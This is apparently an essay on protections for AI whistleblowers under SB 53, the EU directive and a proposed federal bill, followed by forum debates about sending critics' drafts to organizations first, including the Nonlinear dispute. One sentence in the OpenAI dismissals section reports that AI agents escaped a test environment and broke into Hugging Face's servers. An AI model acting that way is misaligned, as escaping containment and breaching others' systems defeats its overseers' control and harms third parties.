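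According to the text on FindLaw, employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need "reasonable cause to believe" that their information shows the danger or a violation. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors and officers at least quarterly, except any whom a report accuses.

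An employee may use that channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly, be identified, and have no claim under this section if the company fires her. LawAI adds that companies can probably work out who sent many anonymous reports, and that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

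Employees outside the safety team also have some protection, because California's general whistleblower law covers anyone who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. If the email about the March test had reached a current employee of a large lab, and the test concerned such a risk, she could send it to the attorney general. The attorney general might then learn that the test ran in April. The lab might have broken no law, because SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but the whistleblower law would still protect the employee if her suspicion had been reasonable.

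SB 53 would not explicitly protect her if she instead posted the email on LessWrong or sent it to a reporter or an independent group that evaluates AI models, even if the danger were imminent.

An employee fired after making a protected report must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee because employers seldom write down that they are retaliating, and because an employee who raises concerns may also have broken a rule. The state fine is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue in the billions, so a lawsuit for damages is the more serious threat.

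### The federal bill

No U.S. federal law specifically protects people who report dangers from AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced by the Republican Chuck Grassley, would do so. It would protect employees, former staff and contractors who report breaches of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths to qualify.

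A worker would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back with double back pay. Her employer could not use a contract to make her give up these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration.

The bill is not law. LegisLetter's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, was updated in June 2026 and showed no action since the bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025. Also in June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

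| | EU directive | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Workers, contractors, volunteers, applicants and former staff | Employees responsible for critical safety risks; other employees for breaches of law | Employees and contractors, current or former |
| What they can report | Breaches of listed EU laws and of the AI Act | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law, security lapses and neglected dangers |
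| Belief required | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Reasonable cause to believe it shows a danger or breach | Reasonable belief that the conduct qualifies |
| Protected recipients | The organization, public authorities and, under conditions, the public | Managers, colleagues who can act, the attorney general and federal authorities | Managers, colleagues who can act, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
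| Press or social media | Yes, under conditions | Not explicitly | No |

None of the three requires the employee to ask the accused for comment. If she reports internally, the organization can answer or fix the problem before the public hears of it. If she goes to a regulator, the investigators can decide when to approach the company. But if she goes straight to the public because of an emergency, the accused may get no chance to respond beforehand. A blogger or reporter who receives her information can ask the accused for comment before publishing.

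### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticizing the company.

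They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, and to support a culture in which staff can criticize openly while protecting trade secrets. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. Finally, they asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

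The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to take their concerns to the public. This resembles the EU's staged approach, except that it has no deadline and nobody to decide whether a process is adequate. A company could therefore call any hotline adequate, and an employee whose complaint was rejected could dispute that, however good the process was.

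Companies have since adopted parts of the proposal. In October 2024 OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which describes an anonymous hotline and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. That month Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. It also set up a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. SB 53 has since required large developers to have an internal reporting channel.

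None of these measures fully meets the request about confidential information. Under Anthropic's promise, a former employee could say publicly that she thought a model was unsafe, but she might not be free to publish the test results behind that view. Readers would have her opinion without the evidence they need to judge it.

### Loyalty, duty and a suspicion without documents

Even when the law protects an insider, she has to decide whether she ought to speak. The philosopher Richard De George, in *Business Ethics* (1982), assumed that employees owe their company some loyalty, so going public needs a justification. Ronald Duska, another business ethicist, argued in 1985 that companies are not proper objects of loyalty, because they employ people to make money and will drop them for the same reason. His argument is more convincing for a frontier lab than for a safety organization of seven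 people who took pay cuts to work on a shared cause. But employees at both have promised to keep certain things confidential, and they need a reason to break that promise whether or not they owe loyalty.

According to De George, an employee is morally permitted to go public if the company will do serious and considerable harm, she has told her immediate superior, and she has then tried every other internal route, up to the board if necessary. She has a duty to go public only if she also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change at a risk worth taking.

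Michael Davis criticized this approach in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). He observed that whistleblowers often reveal wrongdoing too late to prevent harm, and seldom succeed when they try to prevent it, so a theory based on preventing harm doesn't explain much of what they do. He based the duty on complicity instead. In his view, an employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to a suitable representative of it, if she learned it through her work and believes that the organization is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

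Suppose an engineer strongly suspects that her lab hid alarming test results. Two colleagues stopped talking when she asked about the test, and the results page she used to check has disappeared, but she has no documents. On De George's view, she has no duty to go public, but she may be permitted to if the concealment will cause serious harm and the board has ignored her. That seems to give the accused too little protection, because her managers could have removed the page for an innocent reason, and De George's conditions for permission don't require her to rule this out.

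Davis's theory depends more on her role. If she wrote the section of the safety report that left out the results, her own work is helping to mislead people, and she might have a duty to speak even without a document to prove the omission. If she works on billing software, her contribution is probably too remote. In either case, she needs a justified belief, not just a suspicion. The belief must also be true, but she can't tell from her position whether it is, so she may mistakenly think she has a duty.

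Both theories give her a reason to go to a regulator before going public. De George thought documents mattered because they can persuade outsiders, and a regulator may be able to demand the ones she lacks. Davis allows her to tell a suitable representative of the public, and a regulator is arguably one. If she posts her suspicion instead, she will alert the lab that someone is looking for the missing results, which readers will have no way to find.

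### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Insiders may also need a chance to reply. On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (relayed in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI's own accusation was less specific. The company told reporters that its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct, but did not publicly identify the information or any recipient.

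The *Journal* did not name the researchers at first, but later updated the story to identify them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, citing anonymous sources. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), several outlets repeated the names, while TechCrunch told readers it had not confirmed them.

On October 8 the three published a four-page open letter denying wrongdoing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) notes that they addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. The letter was therefore both a complaint to the company and a public disclosure. They wrote that their abrupt dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending or restricting its work with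 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Each researcher also posted an account of the dismissal. Forlini collected these accounts for *Fortune* in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026). Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, wrote that the company told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. In the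 letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

In a post on X on October 9, OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said that the researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In the statement quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told *Fortune* that it had found a number of violations, but again gave no specifics, and it did not link the dismissals to METR.

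The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI could have found real violations and also punished the researchers more harshly because they were inconvenient. SB 53's rules on proof are designed for such mixed motives, but they would help the three researchers only if they had first made a report that the law protects. U.S. Representative Greg Casar called them whistleblowers, but as of October 3, Bot Mutiny had found no report that they had called themselves that.

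OpenAI probably holds most of the evidence that could settle the dispute, including access logs, messages to METR and any request Wang made to its IT staff. It may have legal or privacy reasons not to publish this evidence. But it accused the three of a pattern of misconduct without describing any of it, which left them with nothing specific to disprove. Conjecture was in the same position after Omega's post. Wang's account is easier to test than OpenAI's, because it is possible to check whether a record of her request exists.

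It is unclear whether anyone asked the three researchers for comment before the accusation became public. Early coverage included OpenAI's statement, but Bot Mutiny found none from the researchers in the reports it reviewed up to October 3. The *Journal* may have asked them and received no answer. Later coverage does not resolve this, or show whether OpenAI's investigators heard the researchers' side before the company dismissed them. Korbak said he was called to a meeting, told that the company no longer trusted him, and escorted out by a security guard.

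By the standards journalists apply to companies, the three should have had a chance to respond before the first story, and certainly before the update that named them. Colleagues could already have recognized them from the first version, and the update let any future employer identify them. Their answer reached the public a week after the accusation.

The case also shows a gap in the American protections. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists an independent evaluator such as METR among the protected recipients, although the Right to Warn signatories had asked companies to let staff raise concerns with an independent organization. A researcher whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator therefore depends mostly on the employer's authorization, and would be wise to get it in writing.

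## Whether critics should send a draft first: the debate in the AI safety community

Members of the EA Forum and LessWrong have argued since at least 2017 about whether critics should send an organization a draft before posting criticism of it. A critic who posts there has to contact the organization herself or let it find out when everyone else does, whereas an employee who reports to a regulator can leave it to investigators to question her company.

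Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *Run Posts By Orgs*, argued that she usually should. Kaufman is a longtime member of the effective altruism community in Boston, and his argument has four premises:

- Outsiders often lack important details that the organization has.
- Many people who read a criticism will never see an answer that appears later.
- An organization that didn't expect the criticism therefore has to drop other work, perhaps over a weekend, to answer quickly.
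- Waiting a week usually costs the critic little, unless the matter is urgent.

Kaufman tells organizations which day he plans to publish and offers another day or two if they need it. He thinks critics don't have to change the draft or debate it in private, and can refuse repeated requests for more time. He admitted surprise helps a critic who wants to win, but thought people in the community were supposed to be helping each other get closer to the truth. Sarah Levin, a commenter, replied that members of the community do fight, over methods, values and sometimes power.

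Kaufman's proposal covers only community members who criticize the community's own organizations. He did not ask the same of newspapers, or of a customer complaining about Amazon. The proposal therefore applies more clearly to criticism of a small safety nonprofit than to criticism of a lab such as Anthropic.

Raymond Arnold, who posts on both forums as Raemon, had made a similar proposal in 2017, during a dispute over an essay that accused effective altruists of dishonesty. Arnold called it "necessary" to show criticism to its targets first and suggested waiting a week. One of his reasons was that the target may have already answered the same criticism, in which case the critic should respond to that answer.

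Kaufman's post had a score of 171 on the EA Forum and 19 on LessWrong when one reader compared the two. Another reader attributed the gap to EA Forum members being sick of recent attempts to oust people on flimsy evidence.

### What the critic doesn't know

Kaufman cites a case where sharing a draft helped, a critique of the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by how much they improve people's wellbeing. The institute received the critique in advance and published a detailed answer alongside it. Someone else revised a model by Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and posted the result without first showing it to anyone there. Commenters immediately found a coding error that dramatically changed the conclusions.

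The writer who made that revision took the episode as a reason to check with an organization first. But the episode also shows that public comments can catch a mistake quickly, which is how the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight thinks criticism should work. In *Arguing without warning*, Dynomight says that a critic should normally name what she is refuting and has "zero obligation" to do anything more.

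If a critic raises a doubt in private and the author resolves it, other readers with the same doubt never learn the answer, and readers who would have rejected the answer never learn that there was a problem. Dynomight also argues that a private explanation doesn't fix a bad article, because most people will see only the article. And many authors don't explain anything. Dynomight emailed an education study's authors several times to ask for some missing regression coefficients, and neither those emails nor one from another writer got a response.

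When a commenter cited the essay, Jason, who later ran the Forum's poll on advance notice, replied that critics can give notice and still argue in public by sending the draft and saving all discussion for the comments. That addresses the worry about private debate, but not Dynomight's larger concern that careful criticism is already scarce and any extra step will make it scarcer. Dynomight would skip the warning even when criticizing a friend, so that skipping it doesn't look hostile.

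The essay is about arguments, and its reasoning applies less well to allegations of misconduct. Commenters can't settle whether a lab skipped the March test, because the answer is in the lab's own log. Dynomight also had one reservation, about unequal power, and thought it would be strange for a *New York Times* columnist to devote a column to demolishing an article in a school newspaper. A popular forum user who accuses a seven-person nonprofit is in a somewhat similar position.

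### Whether readers see a late answer

Several commenters on LessWrong thought Kaufman was adapting to a fault in readers. One argued that if people form a lasting opinion from one post and never check for a reply, the community should work on that problem instead of asking critics to accommodate it. He doubted that anyone would choose a job or donate $100,000 because of a post without going back to look for a rebuttal.

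Kaufman answered that some people will see only the criticism, some only the reply, and some both. Even if everybody draws the right conclusion from what they have read, the people who saw only the criticism will be wrong. Most of the resulting decisions are also too small to justify searching for a reply. Kaufman said that when somebody asks him where to donate, he relies on an overall impression of each charity, because he can't recheck hundreds of old posts before making an informal recommendation.

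A voter in Jason's 2025 *Poll* raised a more practical version of the objection. If replies get lost because the forum moves quickly, the voter wrote, that "sounds like a UI issue", and the site should fix its design without making criticism harder. Jason had suggested a similar change in 2023, in which moderators would pin a comment to any post whose subject got no notice. A site could also alert everyone who opened the original post when the accused replies. Neither feature would help a reader who heard about the accusation from a friend.

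A late answer sometimes reaches more people than the criticism did, as Sinergia's response to VettedCauses may have done. A clearer case is Jessica Taylor's 2021 account of her time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, and around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning. The blogger Scott Alexander commented that she had left out important information. Her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), reports that the original post's score then fell from above 200 to 61, while Alexander's comment reached 382.

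Readers clearly saw that reply, but Alexander was one of the best-known writers in the community. A nonprofit's office manager who posts a correction two weeks later can't expect the same attention. Leaving out an objection can also hurt the critic. Many readers seem to have decided that Alexander's comment discredited Taylor, and some called the omission misleading. If she had heard his objection beforehand, she could have addressed it in her original post. But sending a draft to MIRI and CFAR might not have brought it out, because he belonged to neither.

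The claim that a surprised organization must drop everything to respond is also disputable. One commenter on the moderators' 2025 guidance thought that organizations could often leave bad criticism to other forum users and step in only when they had information nobody else did. That would work for a faulty argument, but an allegation about conduct nearly always depends on information that only the organization has, so its staff would have to step in almost every time.

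### What a week costs

Kaufman accepted that some good posts will never appear if critics have to wait. He wrote his own post in one sitting, and said that for people like him, being able to publish soon after writing is a very strong motivation to write at all. He therefore asked organizations not to make critics feel guilty and, in typical cases, not to press for more time.

Kaufman had already learned how burdensome the practice can be. In December 2021 he drafted a critique of Leverage Research, a group founded in 2011 that had spent years on unusual psychological research. *Research Deprioritizing External Communication* (Kaufman, 2022) concluded that the group had probably not made the breakthroughs its former staff described, and that it had misjudged its own work because it stopped seeking outside feedback.

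Leverage's staff found errors and omissions in the draft, and he corrected them. But the emails grew to more than 10,000 words over three weeks, and he ran out of time and motivation. He didn't publish the post until October 2022, ten months after he wrote it, and it didn't cover Leverage's April report on its own inquiry into former members' experiences. He gave Leverage notice again, and its founder still disagreed. The two bet $100 on whether a paper based on the old research would receive 100 outside citations by October 2032.

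Showing Leverage the draft improved it, but the argument that followed delayed publication. The next year, Kaufman advised that a critic can say she will publish as planned and discuss any concerns in the comments. Doing that would have avoided most of the delay.

Ben Pace, who published the investigation of Nonlinear later that year, raised a different concern. He said that nobody needed to check with his own organization, Lightcone, before criticizing it. Public criticism of MIRI and CFAR had made him more confident that he knew how bad things had been there, and that they had not been worse. People can be reassured by silence only if they think they would have heard about any serious problem.

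Pace guessed that a duty to contact the target would have made two such criticisms roughly 40% more likely to go unpublished or to appear a year late. That could make the absence of criticism less reassuring to readers. Suppose that one organization in ten mistreats its staff, and that critics publicly expose 80% of those and accuse no others. An organization with no critics then has about a 2% chance of being a bad one. If a notice norm cut the share exposed to 40%, the chance would rise to about 6%.

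But notice also makes published allegations more reliable, because the accused have had a chance to correct them. The norm is worth having if it prevents enough false or exaggerated allegations to outweigh the true ones it deters, but nobody in the debate had data on how many of either there were.

Another complaint was that sending a draft first puts all the extra work on critics. One commenter wanted organizations to commit in return to answering early questions quickly and reliably, so that a critic could learn her concern was unfounded before spending dozens of hours on a polished post. Kaufman liked the idea but pointed out that many questions take far more effort to answer than to ask, and that a finished draft shows that the critic cares about the answer. A small organization could still promise to answer, say, one factual question within a week, which would often save it from responding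 to a whole post.

### Critics who are afraid

After commenters objected that some organizations retaliate, Kaufman added two exceptions to his proposal. Critics need not give notice if they fear that the organization will retaliate or otherwise behave badly, or if they have had a bad experience with it and want no further contact. His example was Zoe Curzi, a former Leverage researcher who in October 2021 published an account of her time there. He assumed that she had not warned Leverage, and thought that was fine.

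Other evidence suggests that she had reason to be wary. A commenter on *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous LessWrong post from the previous month, cited her account as saying that departing staff had unofficially signed an agreement not to speak badly of the group. In *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*, the LessWrong discussion of her account, a man who had visited Leverage for a couple of months in 2014 confirmed much of what she described. He had criticized the group anonymously in 2018, and when he began to comment openly in 2021, someone immediately emailed him that Leverage's founder suspected him of writing the earlier post.

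Leverage was still able to give its side without advance notice. Its founder published a response, and the group released its inquiry report about six months later. The lack of notice may have hurt Leverage with some readers who saw only Curzi's account.

Taylor's case is harder to fit to the exceptions. She was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, and wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that she had said little publicly about it, largely out of fear. She found it easier to speak after Curzi had spoken and LessWrong readers had received Curzi's post well. If a notice requirement had kept Curzi quiet, it might have kept Taylor quiet too. But Taylor had left MIRI four years earlier, and it would have been hard for anyone, including her, to say how likely retaliation still was, so exceptions based on fear have to rely on the critic's own judgment.

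Kaufman added the exceptions partly in response to Pace, who said afterwards that they helped a lot. Pace had argued that critics may be afraid of retaliation and also afraid to say so, in case that provokes it. If the community agrees that critics should give notice, readers can suspect that the whole post was written in bad faith when a critic gives no notice and doesn't explain why. The exceptions don't entirely solve this problem, because readers can't tell that a critic is relying on one unless she says so. Pace also described avoidance that has little to do with retaliation. At university, he felt so disliked by his professors that he once couldn't bring himself to hand in a problem set he had finished.

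A critic who knows nothing about an organization's record has a similar problem. Levin said she would show a draft to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had celebrated its critics and paid them large prizes, but not to another organization that she said had broken a critic's confidence to prepare its rebuttal. In her view, an organization has to demonstrate that it will cooperate, and a newcomer who hasn't followed years of community disputes shouldn't have to take that on faith. She added that Kaufman was unusually safe because he knew many of the movement's leading figures and was married to one of them.

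In the same discussion, someone raised the opposite danger, replying to Pace that without healthy skepticism toward anonymous and less accountable reports, readers would have been misled by Ziz. Ziz was at the center of a group that had split from the community around CFAR, which the group considered corrupt. A malicious accuser can claim to fear retaliation as easily as an honest one, and readers often have no way to tell them apart.

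The exceptions can excuse a critic for not giving notice, but they don't make her evidence stronger. If Curzi had good reason not to warn Leverage, readers shouldn't think less of her for it. By the earlier reasoning about one-sided searches, they should still have been less certain of her claims until they heard Leverage's response. Levin's remedy was to stop trusting accusations from throwaway accounts when nobody can verify them. A participant in the Leverage discussion made the milder request that people stop writing "it has been alleged" and either link to the accuser or make the claim themselves. Readers then know whom to ask for the facts, and the allegation doesn't keep circulating with no one responsible for it.

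### The moderators' practices and the poll

In April 2025 Toby Tremlett wrote that the EA Forum's moderators encouraged critics, in almost all cases, to contact people before posting criticism of their work. They also encouraged critics to give enough notice, where possible, for a reply to appear alongside the post. This did not apply to critical comments, because most readers would miss a comment delayed by a week. Tremlett said the best reason not to make contact was that doing so would stop the critic from posting.

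The moderators would not ban anyone or hide a post for lack of notice, and Tremlett changed the word "norm" to "practice" in parts of the text to make this clearer. The moderators also offered to contact the subject themselves if a critic emailed them a link to her draft. They would then collect the subject's comments and publish them with the draft as a dialogue.

The offer partly addresses Pace's concern, because a frightened critic can get an answer without dealing with the organization herself. But it doesn't keep her anonymous if the details identify her. Critics can also expose people by accident, as one critic of a charity nearly did when he shared a draft that still had his anonymous reviewers' comments attached. And because the Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Forum, a critic of the Centre would be giving the draft to its own staff.

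Commenters doubted that sending a draft would stay optional, even if there were no penalty for not doing it. One who cited Dynomight pointed out that a critic looks lazy if she says she would not have posted had she been required to contact the organization first. This makes it hard for the critics whom Tremlett's exception is meant to help to defend it. Another commenter expected that arguments about whether the critic had given enough notice would crowd out discussion of the criticism itself, and worried that the expectation to send a draft would most burden critics of popular or influential organizations.

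Jason, a public-sector lawyer, thought the community had a role in enforcing the practice. If a critic gave no notice and no good reason for skipping it, readers could downvote the post or decline to engage until the organization had time to reply. Declining to engage seems better because it gives the organization time to reply, as notice would have, while a downvote can push a true allegation off the front page.

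He then polled the community on whether giving advance notice of critical posts should be "seen as optional" or "almost always done". *Using the EA Forum’s Poll Feature* explains that voters drag an icon along a line between the two answers, and that a percentage beside each comment shows how strongly its author voted. Jason had guessed that the median voter would be about 70% of the way toward "done in almost all cases", which he would have taken as evidence of a flexible norm.

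The voters who explained their votes leaned toward notice. One called it a good default that circumstances could override, and another said it should depend on how much money the organization had and how harsh the criticism was. But one voter warned of "Trivial Inconveniences", small obstacles that stop people from doing things. On the Forum's page for the poll, *Poll advance notice of critical posts*, one voter moved from 20% toward "optional" to 80% toward "almost always done" after reading Jason's definition of criticism properly. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been about what counts as criticism, since it is much easier to support notice for allegations of misconduct than for every disagreement with a report.

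A second question asked how much notice was enough in an ordinary case, with a midpoint of about a week. One voter preferred two weeks, which would give an organization time to write a few paragraphs and point out any important errors, and considered anything longer a burden on the critic. Another suggested three weeks, because a key person in a small team could be away for two. This voter also wanted critics to confirm that the organization had received the message, since it might have gone to a spam folder.

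### A safe harbour for critics

Jason agreed that the right amount of time varied, but he wanted critics to have a "semi-clear safe harbor". In law, a safe harbour is a rule that protects anyone who meets a stated condition. If the community settled on seven days, for example, no one could fault a critic for giving seven days and refusing an eighth. Without a minimum, Jason expected endless argument over whether each critic had waited long enough. The 2023 dispute over Nonlinear had included that argument.

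A smaller dispute in April 2025 shows how two sides can fall out over timing even when both are trying to cooperate. VettedCauses, which had accused the animal charity Sinergia of making false claims, was preparing a second article about Sinergia. *Request for Guidance* (VettedCauses, 2025) describes the group's first attempt to show a charity a draft.

On March 26 VettedCauses promised to share the article with Sinergia at least 24 hours before publication, "or more if you would prefer". Sinergia's director replied that her staff would say how long they needed once they had read it. VettedCauses didn't recognize this as a request for more time. On April 4 it announced that it would publish on April 10, and its team stayed up past five in the morning on several nights to finish. Sinergia received the draft on the morning of April 9, without most of its citations. When Sinergia complained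 that afternoon, VettedCauses asked the forum whether it could publish the next day.

Jason advised against it. Kaufman, whom VettedCauses had asked to look at the emails, called 24 hours "way too short to be practical" and thought the group should have offered about a week from the start. Tremlett, who was not speaking as a moderator, wrote that a day's notice was barely better than none for a busy charity. VettedCauses postponed the article.

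A published minimum reply period would have helped both VettedCauses and Sinergia. VettedCauses would have known that 24 hours was too short, and Sinergia would have known that it couldn't set the deadline itself after reading the draft. The rule would also have to define when the period starts. VettedCauses gave six days' warning of the publication date but only one day with the text, and an organization can't check quotations it hasn't seen. The period should probably start when the organization confirms receipt of either the draft or a list of allegations detailed enough to answer.

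A safe harbour would not have to condemn critics who gave less time. Those with an urgent warning, or with Curzi's reasons for avoiding contact, would still have to explain themselves, as they do now. The greater difficulty is that critics may treat the minimum as enough for every case. Jason's poll described an ordinary case as moderately complex, needing input from several people but little new investigation, and a week is reasonable for that. But a small organization facing a post with twenty allegations about events several years ago would have to search old messages and contact former staff. A critic who had spent months collecting the material could follow a seven-day rule without giving the organization a fair chance to answer.

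## The Nonlinear investigation and the refused week

Ben Pace gave Nonlinear just under a week's notice of a post he had been researching for six months. When the organization asked for one more week, he refused. The post appeared in September 2023, and Nonlinear published its full answer about 14 weeks later.

### Six months of research

Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded Nonlinear in 2021. According to the blogger Ozy Brennan, its projects included a podcast of forum posts read aloud by software, prizes for blog posts, and fast grants to charities that lost their funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. In the first half of 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Nonlinear $599,000, but most of its money came from Spartz. The founders traveled from country to country with Spartz's brother Drew, and two employees, whom Pace called Alice and Chloe, lived with them for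 several months. Both employees left in mid-2022 and later told Pace about very low cash pay, isolation, and fear of what Nonlinear would do if they criticized it.

Pace managed a shared workspace, the Lightcone Offices, which Woods and Drew Spartz visited in March 2023. On March 7 someone there warned him about Nonlinear's treatment of two former employees. Pace proposed posting a paragraph in the office's chat saying that he had heard anonymous complaints, could not vouch for them, and thought it more likely than not that something seriously bad had happened. The person who had warned him objected that even this could lead to reprisals against the former employees, and asked him not to speak to Woods. He spoke to her anyway that day, for 30 to 40 minutes.

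The former employees didn't want a weak post because they expected readers to dismiss it, after which Nonlinear might quietly approach their new employers. So Pace kept gathering material until he could vouch for the main accusations himself, and the single paragraph became a post of more than 10,000 words. The extra material made the accusations harder to ignore, but it also gave Nonlinear much more to answer in a week.

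Estimates of how long the investigation took vary widely. In the post, Pace estimated 100 to 200 hours, including more than 30 hours of calls with 10 to 15 people. Eight days later he put his own time at about 320 hours. Oliver Habryka, his colleague at Lightcone, estimated somewhat over 1,000 hours, because he also counted the time of other staff and two or three outside collaborators. He acknowledged that Lightcone had no detailed time records. By any of these estimates, Pace spent only a small part of the investigation talking to the people he was investigating.

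### The last week

On August 30, Alice and Chloe gave written consent to publication. Pace told Nonlinear what he was planning on Friday, September 1. In *All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies*, he explained that he had kept quiet until then because people were very afraid of retaliation, and that he believed he could not have gathered the evidence without promising to keep quiet.

Pace sent Nonlinear a list of concerns and discussed them with the founders on a three-hour call about 60 hours before publication. *Effective Aspersions*, by TracingWoodgrains, reports that the founders told him the list contained exaggerations and fabrications. The founders asked for a week to put together their evidence, and Pace and Habryka refused. Nonlinear later said the founders had expected the call to be the first of many.

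On September 6 Spencer Greenberg, who runs a project that repeats published psychology studies, received a nearly final draft. He was friendly with people on both sides and had informally advised Nonlinear without pay. He noticed that the draft used bad reviews of Emerson Spartz's former company as evidence about Spartz, although the reviews described the company after Spartz had left. Pace corrected this, and recalled toning down another claim that Greenberg disputed. According to *Effective Aspersions*, two hours before publication Greenberg sent message records that contradicted a claim in the post, and Lightcone decided it was too late to make changes.

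Nonlinear's messages became more urgent as the deadline approached. Emerson Spartz finally wrote that if the post appeared unchanged, Nonlinear would sue Lightcone and Pace personally "for the maximum damages permitted by law". Pace published on September 7 (Brennan gives the date as September 6).

Pace then paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each from his own money, as he had announced in the post. He had been considering a payment since early April, and described the money as compensation for their courage and the dozens of hours they had spent helping him. *Effective Aspersions* points out that most mainstream American newspapers forbid paying sources, partly because it can make reporters less objective. Nonlinear argued that someone who had committed $10,000 and six months to a story would be hard to convince that it was wrong. Pace's disclosure at least let readers take the payments into account.

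### What another week would have changed

Nonlinear soon said it disputed 85 claims in the post. Its evidence on a few of them shows what Pace could have learned by waiting.

Pace wrote that, as he understood it, Nonlinear had employed about four remote interns, one remote employee, and the two people who lived with the founders. He also wrote that Alice was the only person to go through its incubator, a program for starting new projects. Nonlinear replied that it had employed 21 people and incubated six besides Alice. Brennan counted at least 12 to 14 workers, many of them unpaid. Pace told Brennan that Woods was padding the list with short-term contractors and volunteers. Brennan thought the headcount depended on who counts as an employee, but concluded that Pace was wrong about the incubator.

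Pace didn't need a week to check either figure. He could have emailed Nonlinear one question months earlier without revealing a source, though it might have made the founders suspicious. He would probably have changed both sentences after reading the reply.

Nonlinear used the larger number to argue that only 2 of its 21 employees had complained, and that one would expect about as many at any organization. When a search is one-sided, readers do need to know how many people had nothing bad to report. But a remote intern could say little about living with the founders. If only two employees lived with them, as Pace wrote, then both complained. The correct headcount therefore weakens general claims about how Nonlinear treated its staff, but hardly affects the complaints about the shared household.

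Pace reported Alice's account that when she had covid abroad, none of her housemates would go out to buy her vegan food, and that she hardly ate for two days. Directly below, he noted that Nonlinear disputed this and said it had bought her vegan burgers, and that Alice denied receiving any.

Within days of publication, Nonlinear posted screenshots of messages from the time. They supported its account that there was vegan food in the house, and that Woods had offered to cook it and, though also ill, had gone out to buy mashed potatoes and cooked them for Alice. But they also showed Alice asking repeatedly for a vegan burger and fries and, by one reader's count, waiting two and a half hours for a side salad. Several readers thought the messages made Nonlinear look worse.

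Pace had seen some of these messages before he published. Nonlinear said it had shown him the ones about the food in the house and the plan to fetch more, but not the ones about the mashed potatoes. The messages he had seen gave him reason to rewrite the claim that nobody was willing to go out, and the ones about the mashed potatoes would have contradicted it directly. With another week, he could have written that Alice was ill and hungry, that the others were slow to get her what she asked for, and that Woods eventually brought her something else. Alice would still have had a complaint, but readers would have been less likely to conclude that her housemates had refused to feed her.

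Pace wrote that Nonlinear had verbally agreed to pay Chloe the equivalent of about $75,000 a year, but that she received only $1,000 a month plus rent, groceries and travel. Nonlinear produced a written contract and recordings of her job interviews. It said it had always offered a $1,000 monthly stipend plus expenses, and had estimated the total value at around $70,000. It also said that it had told Pace it had proof, and that he had refused to look.

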